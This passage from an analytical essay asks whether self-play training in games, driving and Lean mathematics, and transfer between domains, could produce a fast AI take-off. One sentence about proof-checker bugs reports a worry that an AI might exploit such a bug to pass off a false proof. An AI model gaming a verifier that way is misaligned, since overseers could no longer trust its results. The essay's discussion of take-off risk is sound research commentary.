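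Their program, DORA, learned without human games or specially designed rewards. Each turn, it starts with a few candidate moves and computes an equilibrium among them. It then takes one of the better moves, changes the orders of units around a single place on the map, and adds the new move to the list if it does better. This local search raised the program's strength by about 100 Elo points, whereas searching for new moves at random added about 30. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players after a correction for luck. As with KataGo, an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA could do so, winning about 90 per cent of the time.

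The seven-player game went very differently. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version without negotiation, in which players communicate only through their moves. They tested DORA in games with one copy of one program and six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the lone player would average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

| Lone player | Six other players | Lone player's score |
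|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Copies from a separate DORA run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Self-play program that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA played Diplomacy well with copies of itself but badly with other players, including a version of DORA that differed only in its random starting point. An attack in Diplomacy often needs two players to cooperate, and their orders must match exactly. It may hardly matter which player attacks and which gives support, as long as both expect the same thing. Each training run settled on its own conventions, and DORA could not have learned which ones people use from more self-play.

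All the players in these tests were programs, so SearchBot is only a stand-in for human partners. Starting from human games may be a remedy, since it made self-play very effective among human-like players (last row). *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) develops this idea by using self-play to find stronger moves, with a penalty for straying too far from a model of how people play. The difficulty is likely to come up beyond board games, because negotiation, management and trade also depend on shared expectations among several parties.

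### Driving

Driving has both problems, since cars share the road with people and no simulator of the road is exact. In the most ambitious test so far, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI driver for Apple without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once on one eight-GPU machine. In under ten days, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, which would take one driver 9,500 years. At the stated price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

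One small network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The software gave each its own destination, size and priorities, so that some drove cautiously while others would run red lights or, rarely, drive against the traffic. This variety partly served the same purpose as AlphaStar's league. The reward function gave points for reaching the destination and deducted them for collisions, sudden movements and breaking traffic rules.

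Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the self-taught driver on three benchmarks that other groups had built. CARLA stages hazards along routes of one to three kilometres, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds from recordings of real traffic. The driver beat the best earlier system on each benchmark, even though each of those systems had been built for that benchmark. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged that it had caused only five and could have avoided those. In many of the others, the scene began with a collision already under way, or a simulated car swerved into the driver's path.

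The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and rewards steady progress. This uncertainty about the right score is a problem because a program would learn different habits depending on which one it trained hard on.

In a longer simulation, the driver covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The paper cites an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. This comparison favours the program, because every other road user in the simulation ran the same network with its priorities set to safety. They already shared conventions for how to behave, as six copies of DORA would.

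None of these tests took place on a real road. The driver received lists of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, so it never had to recognise a cyclist in a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier results in this field were limited to such inputs, and describes training on simulated camera images instead. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, as a step towards using such a driver in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting models did not match Gigaflow's performance.

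According to *SPACeR* (2025), a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads is that the programs learn to drive in ways people cannot predict. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of remedy as in Diplomacy. They used 30 minutes of human driving data to penalise unusual behaviour during training, and the resulting program coordinated well with recorded human traffic. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. This is encouraging for P4, because it suggests a very small amount of human data can sometimes make up for what self-play lacks.

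Companies have started to use the method. PlusAI (2026), which develops software for self-driving lorries, says it trains its system by self-play, but that a separate safety layer checks every planned path before the lorry follows it. This is a sensible precaution because the simulator is only approximate.

### How a proof checker turns mathematics into a game

Mathematics is the largest field to which researchers have extended game-like training. People state theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and prove them with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small program at the core of Lean checks the whole proof. The rules are therefore explicit, the simulator is exact, and the score does not depend on anyone's opinion.

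*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system closely modelled on AlphaZero. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into parts that all have to succeed, the longest part determines the score. For example, a proof with one part of 5 tactics and another of 12 scores −12 rather than −17.

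Tactics are pieces of text, so their number is unlimited. AlphaProof therefore uses a language model to propose a few promising ones for the search to try. The model first learned from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. Without this training, the search would have been as hopeless as trying random commands in StarCraft.

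The lack of an opponent was harder to make up for. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and self-play produces all the other positions. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million statements in Lean. Many translations were poor, but that didn't matter much, because even a garbled statement is either provable or not. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, so it could learn from false statements as well as true ones.

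For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof could also generate many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those before returning to the original. The variants serve much the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent, since some are likely to be just within the system's ability. The share of hard test problems that AlphaProof solved was 15 percentage points higher with this training than with 12 hours of search on a single chip.

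AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (4,000 TPUs running for 20 days). At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry program, it earned a silver medallist's score, though it took days of computing.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

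The next advances came largely from general language models. In April 2026, according to the Lean project's website, OpenAI used ChatGPT 5.5 internally to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Lean verified the proof. In May, an OpenAI language model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

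In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out the results fully in Lean. A month later the company released 706 significant results at once.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's general language model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the Riemann hypothesis. After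 that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper that a mathematician could read. It was too long to check by hand in a reasonable time. But Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the announcement, that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The checker gave the kind of quick and certain score that self-play has in Go, for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

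Even this score depends on people in two places. First, someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Volunteers compared what Alpöge had proved with the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two separate tools found an exact match. Second, someone has to make sure that the checker is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in 2026 in bugs found in proof checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might use such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had seen no AI do so unless asked to, but he built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. His checker was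 one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

The proof came sooner than nearly everyone expected. In August 2026, Claude had improved a related result about prime numbers after Anthropic set it to work on the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, and the proof followed about three months later. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement.

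Google DeepMind (2024) had announced AlphaProof on 25 July 2024, so AI took 22 months to get from a silver medal in a school contest to the unit distance result, and nearly 28 to get to the Riemann hypothesis. Those 28 months are about 5,000 times as long as the four hours AlphaZero needed to pass the best chess program, but they are development time, while the four hours are part of one training run. AlphaProof's main training would take 20 days on 4,000 chips, which is only about 120 times as long as AlphaZero's four hours. The 28 months compare more naturally with the two years between AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui and the publication of AlphaGo Zero. By that measure, AI advanced through mathematics, a far larger field, at roughly the pace of its late burst in Go, which is still too slow for a fast take-off.

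Yudkowsky read the Riemann proof as a warning. He wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", which he thought included improving AI itself. Williams leaves open the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

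The other cases favour a version of Yudkowsky's claim. Mathematics lacks a small set of moves and an evenly matched opponent, but researchers found substitutes for both. My one reservation is that these substitutes came from people. Language models could propose sensible steps because they had read human mathematics, AlphaProof's exercises began as human problems, and Alpöge steered Claude towards the ideas that worked. StarCraft, Diplomacy and driving also needed human examples where self-play fell short. Nobody has found a comparable substitute for a score that is certain. Even in driving, where a collision is easy to detect, benchmarks differ on how to score other aspects of driving.

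The direct version of the argument is strongest for tasks that have an exact simulator, a score known with certainty, and plenty of human examples to start from. The table compares each case with the six conditions.

| Case | Known rules | Exact simulator | Cheap trials | Certain score | Searchable moves | Matched opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Superhuman in days, but open to attack |
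| Six-player poker | Yes | In training, but hidden cards block it in play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a guarantee | Superhuman |
| StarCraft II | Yes | In training, but the hidden map blocks it in play | Yes | Yes | No, so AlphaStar copied human games first | Only with a league | Better than 99.8% of ranked players |
| Two-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a special search | Yes | Superhuman, but open to attack |
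| Seven-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a special search | No, because copies share private conventions | Below average among human-like programs |
| Driving | Traffic law, but not how people behave | No | Only in simulation | Partly | Yes | Partly, through varied copies | Best benchmark scores, all in simulation |
| Mathematics in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once people have checked the statement | No, so a language model proposes steps | No, so problems and their variants replace it | Silver medal in 2024, Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |

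## Whether skill learned in one domain carries over to others

Most jobs lack an exact simulator and an unambiguous score, so no system can practise them the way AlphaGo Zero practised Go. P4 could still be true if practice at games, mathematics and programming also made a system better at jobs it can't practise this way. Arguments about whether skill carries over often go wrong because people use "general" for three different achievements.

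### Three meanings of generality

A learning algorithm is general if it can master many tasks, given a separate training run for each. AlphaZero's algorithm, which learned chess, shogi and Go in separate runs, is general in this sense.

A trained system is general if a single network can do many tasks, such as playing chess, shogi and Go equally well. The network's skills at the three games might still be unrelated, so that practicing chess would not improve its Go.

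Skill transfers when practice at one task causes better performance at another. To measure this, researchers test a system on task B, train it only on task A, and test it on B again. They also need a comparison to rule out other causes of improvement. Suppose a model's mathematics score rises by ten points after practice at poker. If learning to write answers in the expected format would alone have raised the score by eight points, then poker skill accounts for about two of the ten.

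P4 depends on skill in one domain carrying over to others. AlphaZero's success at three games shows that one algorithm can learn different games, but not whether skill at one game helps with another.

### Many simulated tasks: XLand and AdA

Between 2021 and 2023, DeepMind tried to produce agents with broad ability by training them on a huge variety of simulated tasks. Its XLand software generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, walls and coloured objects, and games to play in them, such as bringing two objects together or staying out of an opponent's sight. The first agents, in 2021, trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could then make progress at games that DeepMind had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, often by experimenting until they reached the goal.

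AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, followed in 2023. It used a transformer with a memory of its recent attempts, so it could learn from them without changing its parameters. In new XLand tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did.

This was real transfer, but the new tasks had the same objects, physics and kinds of rule as the practice tasks. An agent that has learned to work out how coloured blocks combine still can't read a contract. Since 2025, several groups have started instead from language models, which can already answer some questions on almost every subject, and tested whether training them on a narrow set of tasks makes them better at other tasks too.

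### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programming exercises and then solve them. Each exercise has a short program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing a few inputs and outputs. A computer checks each answer by running the code, so the reward is verifiable.

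The model also earns a reward for setting exercises of a suitable difficulty. If it solves a share s of its attempts at an exercise, the reward for having written that exercise is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

An exercise that the model solves once in four attempts earns a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This reward keeps the exercises at a suitable difficulty, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go. The only exercise the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the title applies only to this stage of training, because the researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which had already been trained on a vast amount of human text.

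Practice in code raised scores in mathematics. Across six mathematics tests, the average score of a general Qwen model with seven billion parameters rose from 27.5 to 38.4 per cent, and that of a version specialised in programming rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues compared these gains with those of six models that other groups had trained on existing collections of coding problems. Those models gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

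That comparison overstates Absolute Zero's advantage. Four of the six models started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. That version scored 37.0 in mathematics, so it had less to gain. The other two started from the same programming model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with Absolute Zero's 15.2. Absolute Zero's lead is still large, but Alibaba's tuning had brought the general model almost as far as Absolute Zero brought the programming model.

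Another group had trained the same general model on 8,500 mathematics problems, and it reached 38.5. Training on code therefore improved the model's mathematics as much as training on mathematics did. Either the skill transferred nearly perfectly, or both kinds of training mainly drew out ability the model already had.

On tests similar to the exercises, a model with three billion parameters levelled off after about 200 training steps, while models with seven and 14 billion were still improving. The three models' combined scores in code and mathematics rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, in order of size. Varied exercises also helped, as the general model's mathematics score reached 32.0 instead of 38.4 when it trained only on predicting outputs. Training the model to write better exercises added only 1.4 points to the combined score, so most of the benefit came from solving them.

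### Poker practice and mathematics scores

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tasks further from the subjects of the tests. The models played noughts and crosses, a bargaining game, and Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker. In each game, one model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only for the final result. Training took 400 steps on eight GPUs. The models then took eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The study compared self-play with imitation, in which the same models learned to copy 25,000 games by a larger model.

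| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two already had that training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The last one had learned from a strong reasoning model's worked solutions, and self-play removed only about one in 28 of its remaining errors.

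Liu and colleagues think that the games teach habits of reasoning. They had another language model label the reasoning in 290 games and about 47,000 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, which is expected because fewer mathematics problems need them. These counts are consistent with the explanation but cannot show that the habits caused the higher scores.

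The results depended on the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the models worse. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but the test scores levelled off once the model had found tactics that beat that opponent. Self-play held the win rate near 50 per cent and produced larger gains. Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps because progress had largely stopped by then.

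Much of what self-play taught the smaller Qwen model must have been how to follow the rules, answer in a usable form and think before moving, which ordinary tuning also teaches. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games, including three not used in self-play, the base model won 18.7 per cent on average before self-play and 59.5 per cent after it. Alibaba's ordinary tuned version of the model won 57.6 per cent without any of this practice. In the dice game Pig, the base model won 0.2 per cent of its games and the tuned version won 97.6 per cent.

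### How long the gains last without a checker

Absolute Zero and SPIRAL both used a score that was certain to be correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one in *R-Zero*. They used two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that attempts them. With no answers supplied, the Solver tries each problem several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. If seven out of ten attempts reach the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer.

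The scores on the project page of *R-Zero* suggest that practice in mathematics improved other subjects too, but most of the improvement came in the first round. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mathematics average rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in that round, then to 48.4 and 49.1 in the next two. An overall average that included general reasoning tests went from 27.1 to 34.3, 34.9 and 34.6, so about 95 per cent of the final overall gain came in the first round.

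The method then broke down. *R-Diverse* (2026) continued it for five rounds, and the mathematics score fell to 42.9, almost back to where it started. The Challenger had been repeating old problems and rewording familiar ones. A modified version that penalised both kinds of repetition reached 52.6 after five rounds and was still improving. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also reports this decline. In the first 50 training steps, a measure of the variety of R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20, and the questions later became extremely long. Adding a small amount of human material kept the variety stable.

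Self-play in Go keeps producing new problems because every strong move creates a new position for the opponent to answer. A language model that writes its own exercises needs another source of new problems, or it will keep practising what it has already learned.

### Does the training add abilities?

A higher test score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably the ones it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has made n attempts and c of them were correct, the estimate is

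pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20 per cent. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 20 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first, so its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

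In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with verifiable rewards on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones of the same kind.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
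|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became about four times as likely to solve a practice problem on one attempt, but the share it could solve at all fell. The later training also carried over poorly, even within mathematics. Between steps 150 and 450, the success rate on one attempt (pass@1) rose by 16.4 points on the practice problems but only 3.2 points on new problems.

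Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in mathematics and programming models from other groups, and in an image-reasoning model they trained themselves. On one set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. Because a correct answer can be a lucky guess, the researchers also read the reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model had usually reached the correct answer by valid steps at least once.

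They also explain why Go is different. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, so it had no learned habits to limit what it tried, and its search tried moves the network rated as unlikely. A language model chooses among so many possible sentences that random exploration would be hopeless, so it has to rely on what it learned from human text to produce a sensible attempt. Training can then only reinforce the kinds of attempts it already makes. If all its attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem under common training methods.

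This result suggests a different explanation for the transfer experiments. If practice mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, then training on poker and training on code can raise its mathematics score for the same reason. Such gains should be large for a raw base model and small for one that has already been trained well, which is what Liu and colleagues found. The gains would also be hard to repeat, since a model can learn to use its existing knowledge properly only once.

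Greater reliability is still worth having. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time completes a ten-step job without error in about 0.6 per cent of attempts, and raising that to 90 per cent per step increases the success rate to about 35 per cent. Making many attempts can substitute for reliability only if something can pick out the right one, and outside mathematics and programming there may be no automatic check that can.

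### The reply from longer training, and the work of 2026

Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early. The chip company NVIDIA reported in 2025 that much longer training, a method it calls ProRL, could extend the range of problems a model could solve. But progress stalled after a few thousand training steps, and NVIDIA developed a successor, BroRL, to get past the plateau.

Other test results are less favourable to ProRL. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. He divided each gain into three parts: finishing the answer within a length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For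 the ProRL model at its usual limit, the whole gain in physics came from finishing in time. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five of these successes (3.5 per cent) held up when he resampled them or read the solutions.

Yang's physics results also measure transfer directly, because the 20 models had trained mainly on mathematics. Sixteen of them started from models that nearly always finished in time, and all sixteen became more reliable in physics, by 3.2 points on average. On competition mathematics, reliability rose by about 8 points for models whose starting models finished in time about as often. The two groups are not identical, but these figures suggest that roughly two fifths of the improvement carried over to a neighbouring subject. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 account of practical lessons from such training, reports another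 case of narrowing. After reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points at pass@1, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a more specialised task. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that learned to write specifications, precise and checkable statements of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 96.3 per cent, while the version before reinforcement learning solved 85.7 per cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. Its lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because it had few problems left to solve, so the earlier version might catch up a little further with more attempts. Even so, the 33-to-one difference is hard to explain as only greater reliability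 on problems the model could already solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way to help models with problems they always fail. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of its ability, and picked 20 problems near that limit. A teacher supplied worked solutions to those 20, and then ordinary reinforcement learning resumed. After three rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. A few examples therefore extended the range of problems the models could solve, but the new ideas came from the teacher. Self-play in driving and Diplomacy needed similar outside help.

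Reinforcement learning can evidently add new abilities in some fields, but without outside help it usually just makes models more reliable at what they can already do. These experiments all used models with at most 32 billion parameters and modest budgets, and the largest laboratories may get different results. The OpenAI language model that disproved the unit distance conjecture clearly went beyond the mathematics it had learned from. But the disproof doesn't show how much of that ability came from practice at mathematics, or whether the practice improved the model at anything else.

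### Two readings of uneven ability

Current models can excel at one task and do poorly at another that people find easier. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offered one explanation in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating human data cannot take AI far beyond human knowledge, and that much of the useful data is already in use. They propose that future agents instead learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For example, a health assistant might learn from its user's sleep and heart rate. On this view, current models are uneven because they have had too little experience of their own.

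People on both sides of the dispute about new abilities have drawn on the essay. Zhao and colleagues present Absolute Zero as an early step toward the new era. Yue and colleagues suggest that current training may lack longer interaction with an environment.

Silver has since founded a company on the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that he officially left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and that his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." That would be a far harder test than SPIRAL, whose models were trained on much of what people have written before they played any poker. When the company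 raised the money, it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence*. By September it had hired several of Silver's former colleagues, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar, and arranged to use Google's computers. Kahn reports no experimental results.

Tom Reed takes the opposite view in his May 2026 essay *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks that models have no single general ability that grows over time, and that they get good at whatever they have the chance to practise. He cites a model that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments, which describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single observed failure. Reed argues that if practice on one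 task easily improved performance on others, companies would not need to proceed "one patch at a time".

SPIRAL offers evidence both for and against Reed's view. The smaller Qwen base model won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini, while random moves won 24.5 per cent. Practice at that game alone raised the model's win rate to 56.6 per cent, as Reed would expect. But the ordinary tuned version won 52.7 per cent without SPIRAL's practice, so broad training improved the win rate almost as much without an environment built for the purpose.

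Reed concedes that he may be underrating how well reinforcement learning generalises. He is doubtful mainly because AI companies have not convincingly shown wide transfer, though they would gain a great deal from doing so. He reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when pressed on this point by an interviewer, compared reinforcement learning to training language models in the GPT-2 era. Those models began to generalise once they had read a wide enough range of text, and the same might happen once models have practised in enough environments. Reed considers the analogy weak, but it can be tested. If it is right, then as the range of training environments grows, each new kind should help more with tasks outside the training set.

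The small experiments gave mixed results on whether more varied training helps skills carry over. In SPIRAL, the four-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 per cent on the eight tests after training on poker alone, and only 44.5 per cent after training on all three games. In Absolute Zero, training on three kinds of exercise instead of one raised the mathematics score by 6.4 points. Three games or three kinds of exercise are also far too few to reveal a change that might need thousands.

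Silver and Reed reach different conclusions, but neither expects a system to master medicine by playing board games. Silver wants agents to practise in the real world, and Reed thinks they will have to, partly because he believes most of the data they would need does not yet exist. They disagree about how much practice at one task improves performance at others.

### How much transfer the argument needs

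The direct version of the argument requires practice in closed domains to make a system far better than people at medicine, management and politics within months, without comparable practice in those fields. A system could be superhuman at mathematics and still fall short of this if only two fifths of each gain carried over to physics and less carried over to more distant fields.

The measured effects are much smaller and involve more similar domains. Base models gained about ten points on tests outside the domain they had practised, and already well-trained models gained one or two. Some of those tests include questions on law, health and business, but they are exams with an answer key. None of the experiments tested whether a model that had practised poker or code could treat a patient over several months or keep a company solvent.

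The argument for a fast take-off through recursive self-improvement requires less transfer between domains. It requires only that practice at code and mathematics makes a system better at AI research, which consists largely of code and mathematics.

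## What can be learned only from the world

Practice at code and mathematics will not make a system good at medicine if medicine depends on facts that aren't stored on any computer. Everything in Go follows from the rules, but a chemist can't deduce from any set of rules which drug will work, nor can a company deduce how its rival will respond to a price cut.

Anyone who thinks this difference guarantees a slow take-off needs an assumption that Yudkowsky wanted written down in 2017. They must assume that the world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn, that people have collected those facts over centuries, and that AI can't absorb them quickly from people, even though people learn them from one another.

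He doubted this because people were slow to master Go even though the rules gave them every fact they needed. The time people have spent on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to get the facts about it. But AlphaGo Zero's speed shows only how quickly a program can learn when a simulator lets it gain experience with very little time or effort.

Language models have since learned much of what people have written, so the case for a slow take-off now depends more on facts that people have never written down or not yet discovered.

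### How much experience a mind needs

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind's environment limits its intelligence. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a clever child raised in the jungle would never develop a modern adult's abilities. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else, which would not increase output. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

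Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts the theorem but points out that the real world is far more orderly than a problem picked at random. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails,

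P(next toss is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule requires no prior knowledge of the coin's bias and works for any bias. Yudkowsky concludes that every mind needs some experience, but that nobody has shown that it needs a lot, or that gathering it takes three decades rather than three days. He asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

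Intelligence can reduce the need for experience in some problems but not in others. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 200 tosses will typically be off by about three percentage points, and getting the error down to one point takes about 2,000 tosses. Thinking harder about the same tosses doesn't reduce the error, because they contain no more information. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a person will notice within a dozen tosses, while Laplace's rule will keep predicting about 50 per cent forever. Medicine has problems of both sorts. The shape of a protein follows from physical laws that a clever system might exploit, whereas a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will show up only after very many patients have taken the drug.

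Critics of a fast take-off have pointed to four kinds of information that a fast thinker could lack: the results of experiments that can't be sped up, know-how that nobody has written down, people's reactions to things nobody has tried, and a reliable measure of success.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023) that a chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are simple and deterministic, but inventors and generals have to try things and see what happens. He gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tested 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. Lee expects that even a superintelligent AI would need years of trial and error, expensive machinery and a lot of human help to build the molecular machines that Bostrom describes in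 *Superintelligence*.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the five years of thought shrink to less than two days, but the experiments still take five years. The project finishes about twice as fast. In general, if w is the share of the original time spent waiting and s is the factor by which thinking speeds up,

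speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Even infinitely fast thinking could not shorten the project to less than five years, so a fast take-off in a field like this would require reducing the waiting time.

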